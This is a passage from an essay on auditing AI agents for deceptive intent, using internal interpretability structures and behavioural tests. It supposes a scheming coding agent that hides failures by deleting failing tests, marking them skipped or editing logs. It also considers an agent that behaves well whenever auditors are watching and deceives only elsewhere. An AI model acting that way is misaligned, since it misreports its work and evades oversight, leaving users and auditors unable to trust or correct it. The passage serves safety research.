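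Much of this concern can be restated too, because auditors care about intent largely for what it predicts. An agent that intends to keep its user from learning about the failures should look for another way if the first one stops working. If the developer starts attaching the full log to every report, a careless agent has no particular reason to change what it does, but a scheming agent might delete the failing tests, mark them as skipped or edit the log. The auditor can measure how often this happens, and check whether suppressing one internal structure prevents all these substitutes without making the agent worse at ordinary programming. If it does, that structure affects the agent's behavior in much the way we would expect an intention to.

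This reply doesn't cover an agent that behaves well in every situation auditors can create and would deceive people only in some situation they can't. Varying its apparent beliefs would reveal nothing, there would be no harmful outcomes to work back from, and its component capabilities would look like those of an honest assistant. The auditor's best chance would be to activate internal structures directly, as with node *A* in the tiny network, and see whether any produce deception, but the right structure would have to be found among a great many. Even then, forcing a feature to an unnatural strength can produce behaviour the agent would never choose by itself, so the auditor would still need evidence that something in real use could activate it.
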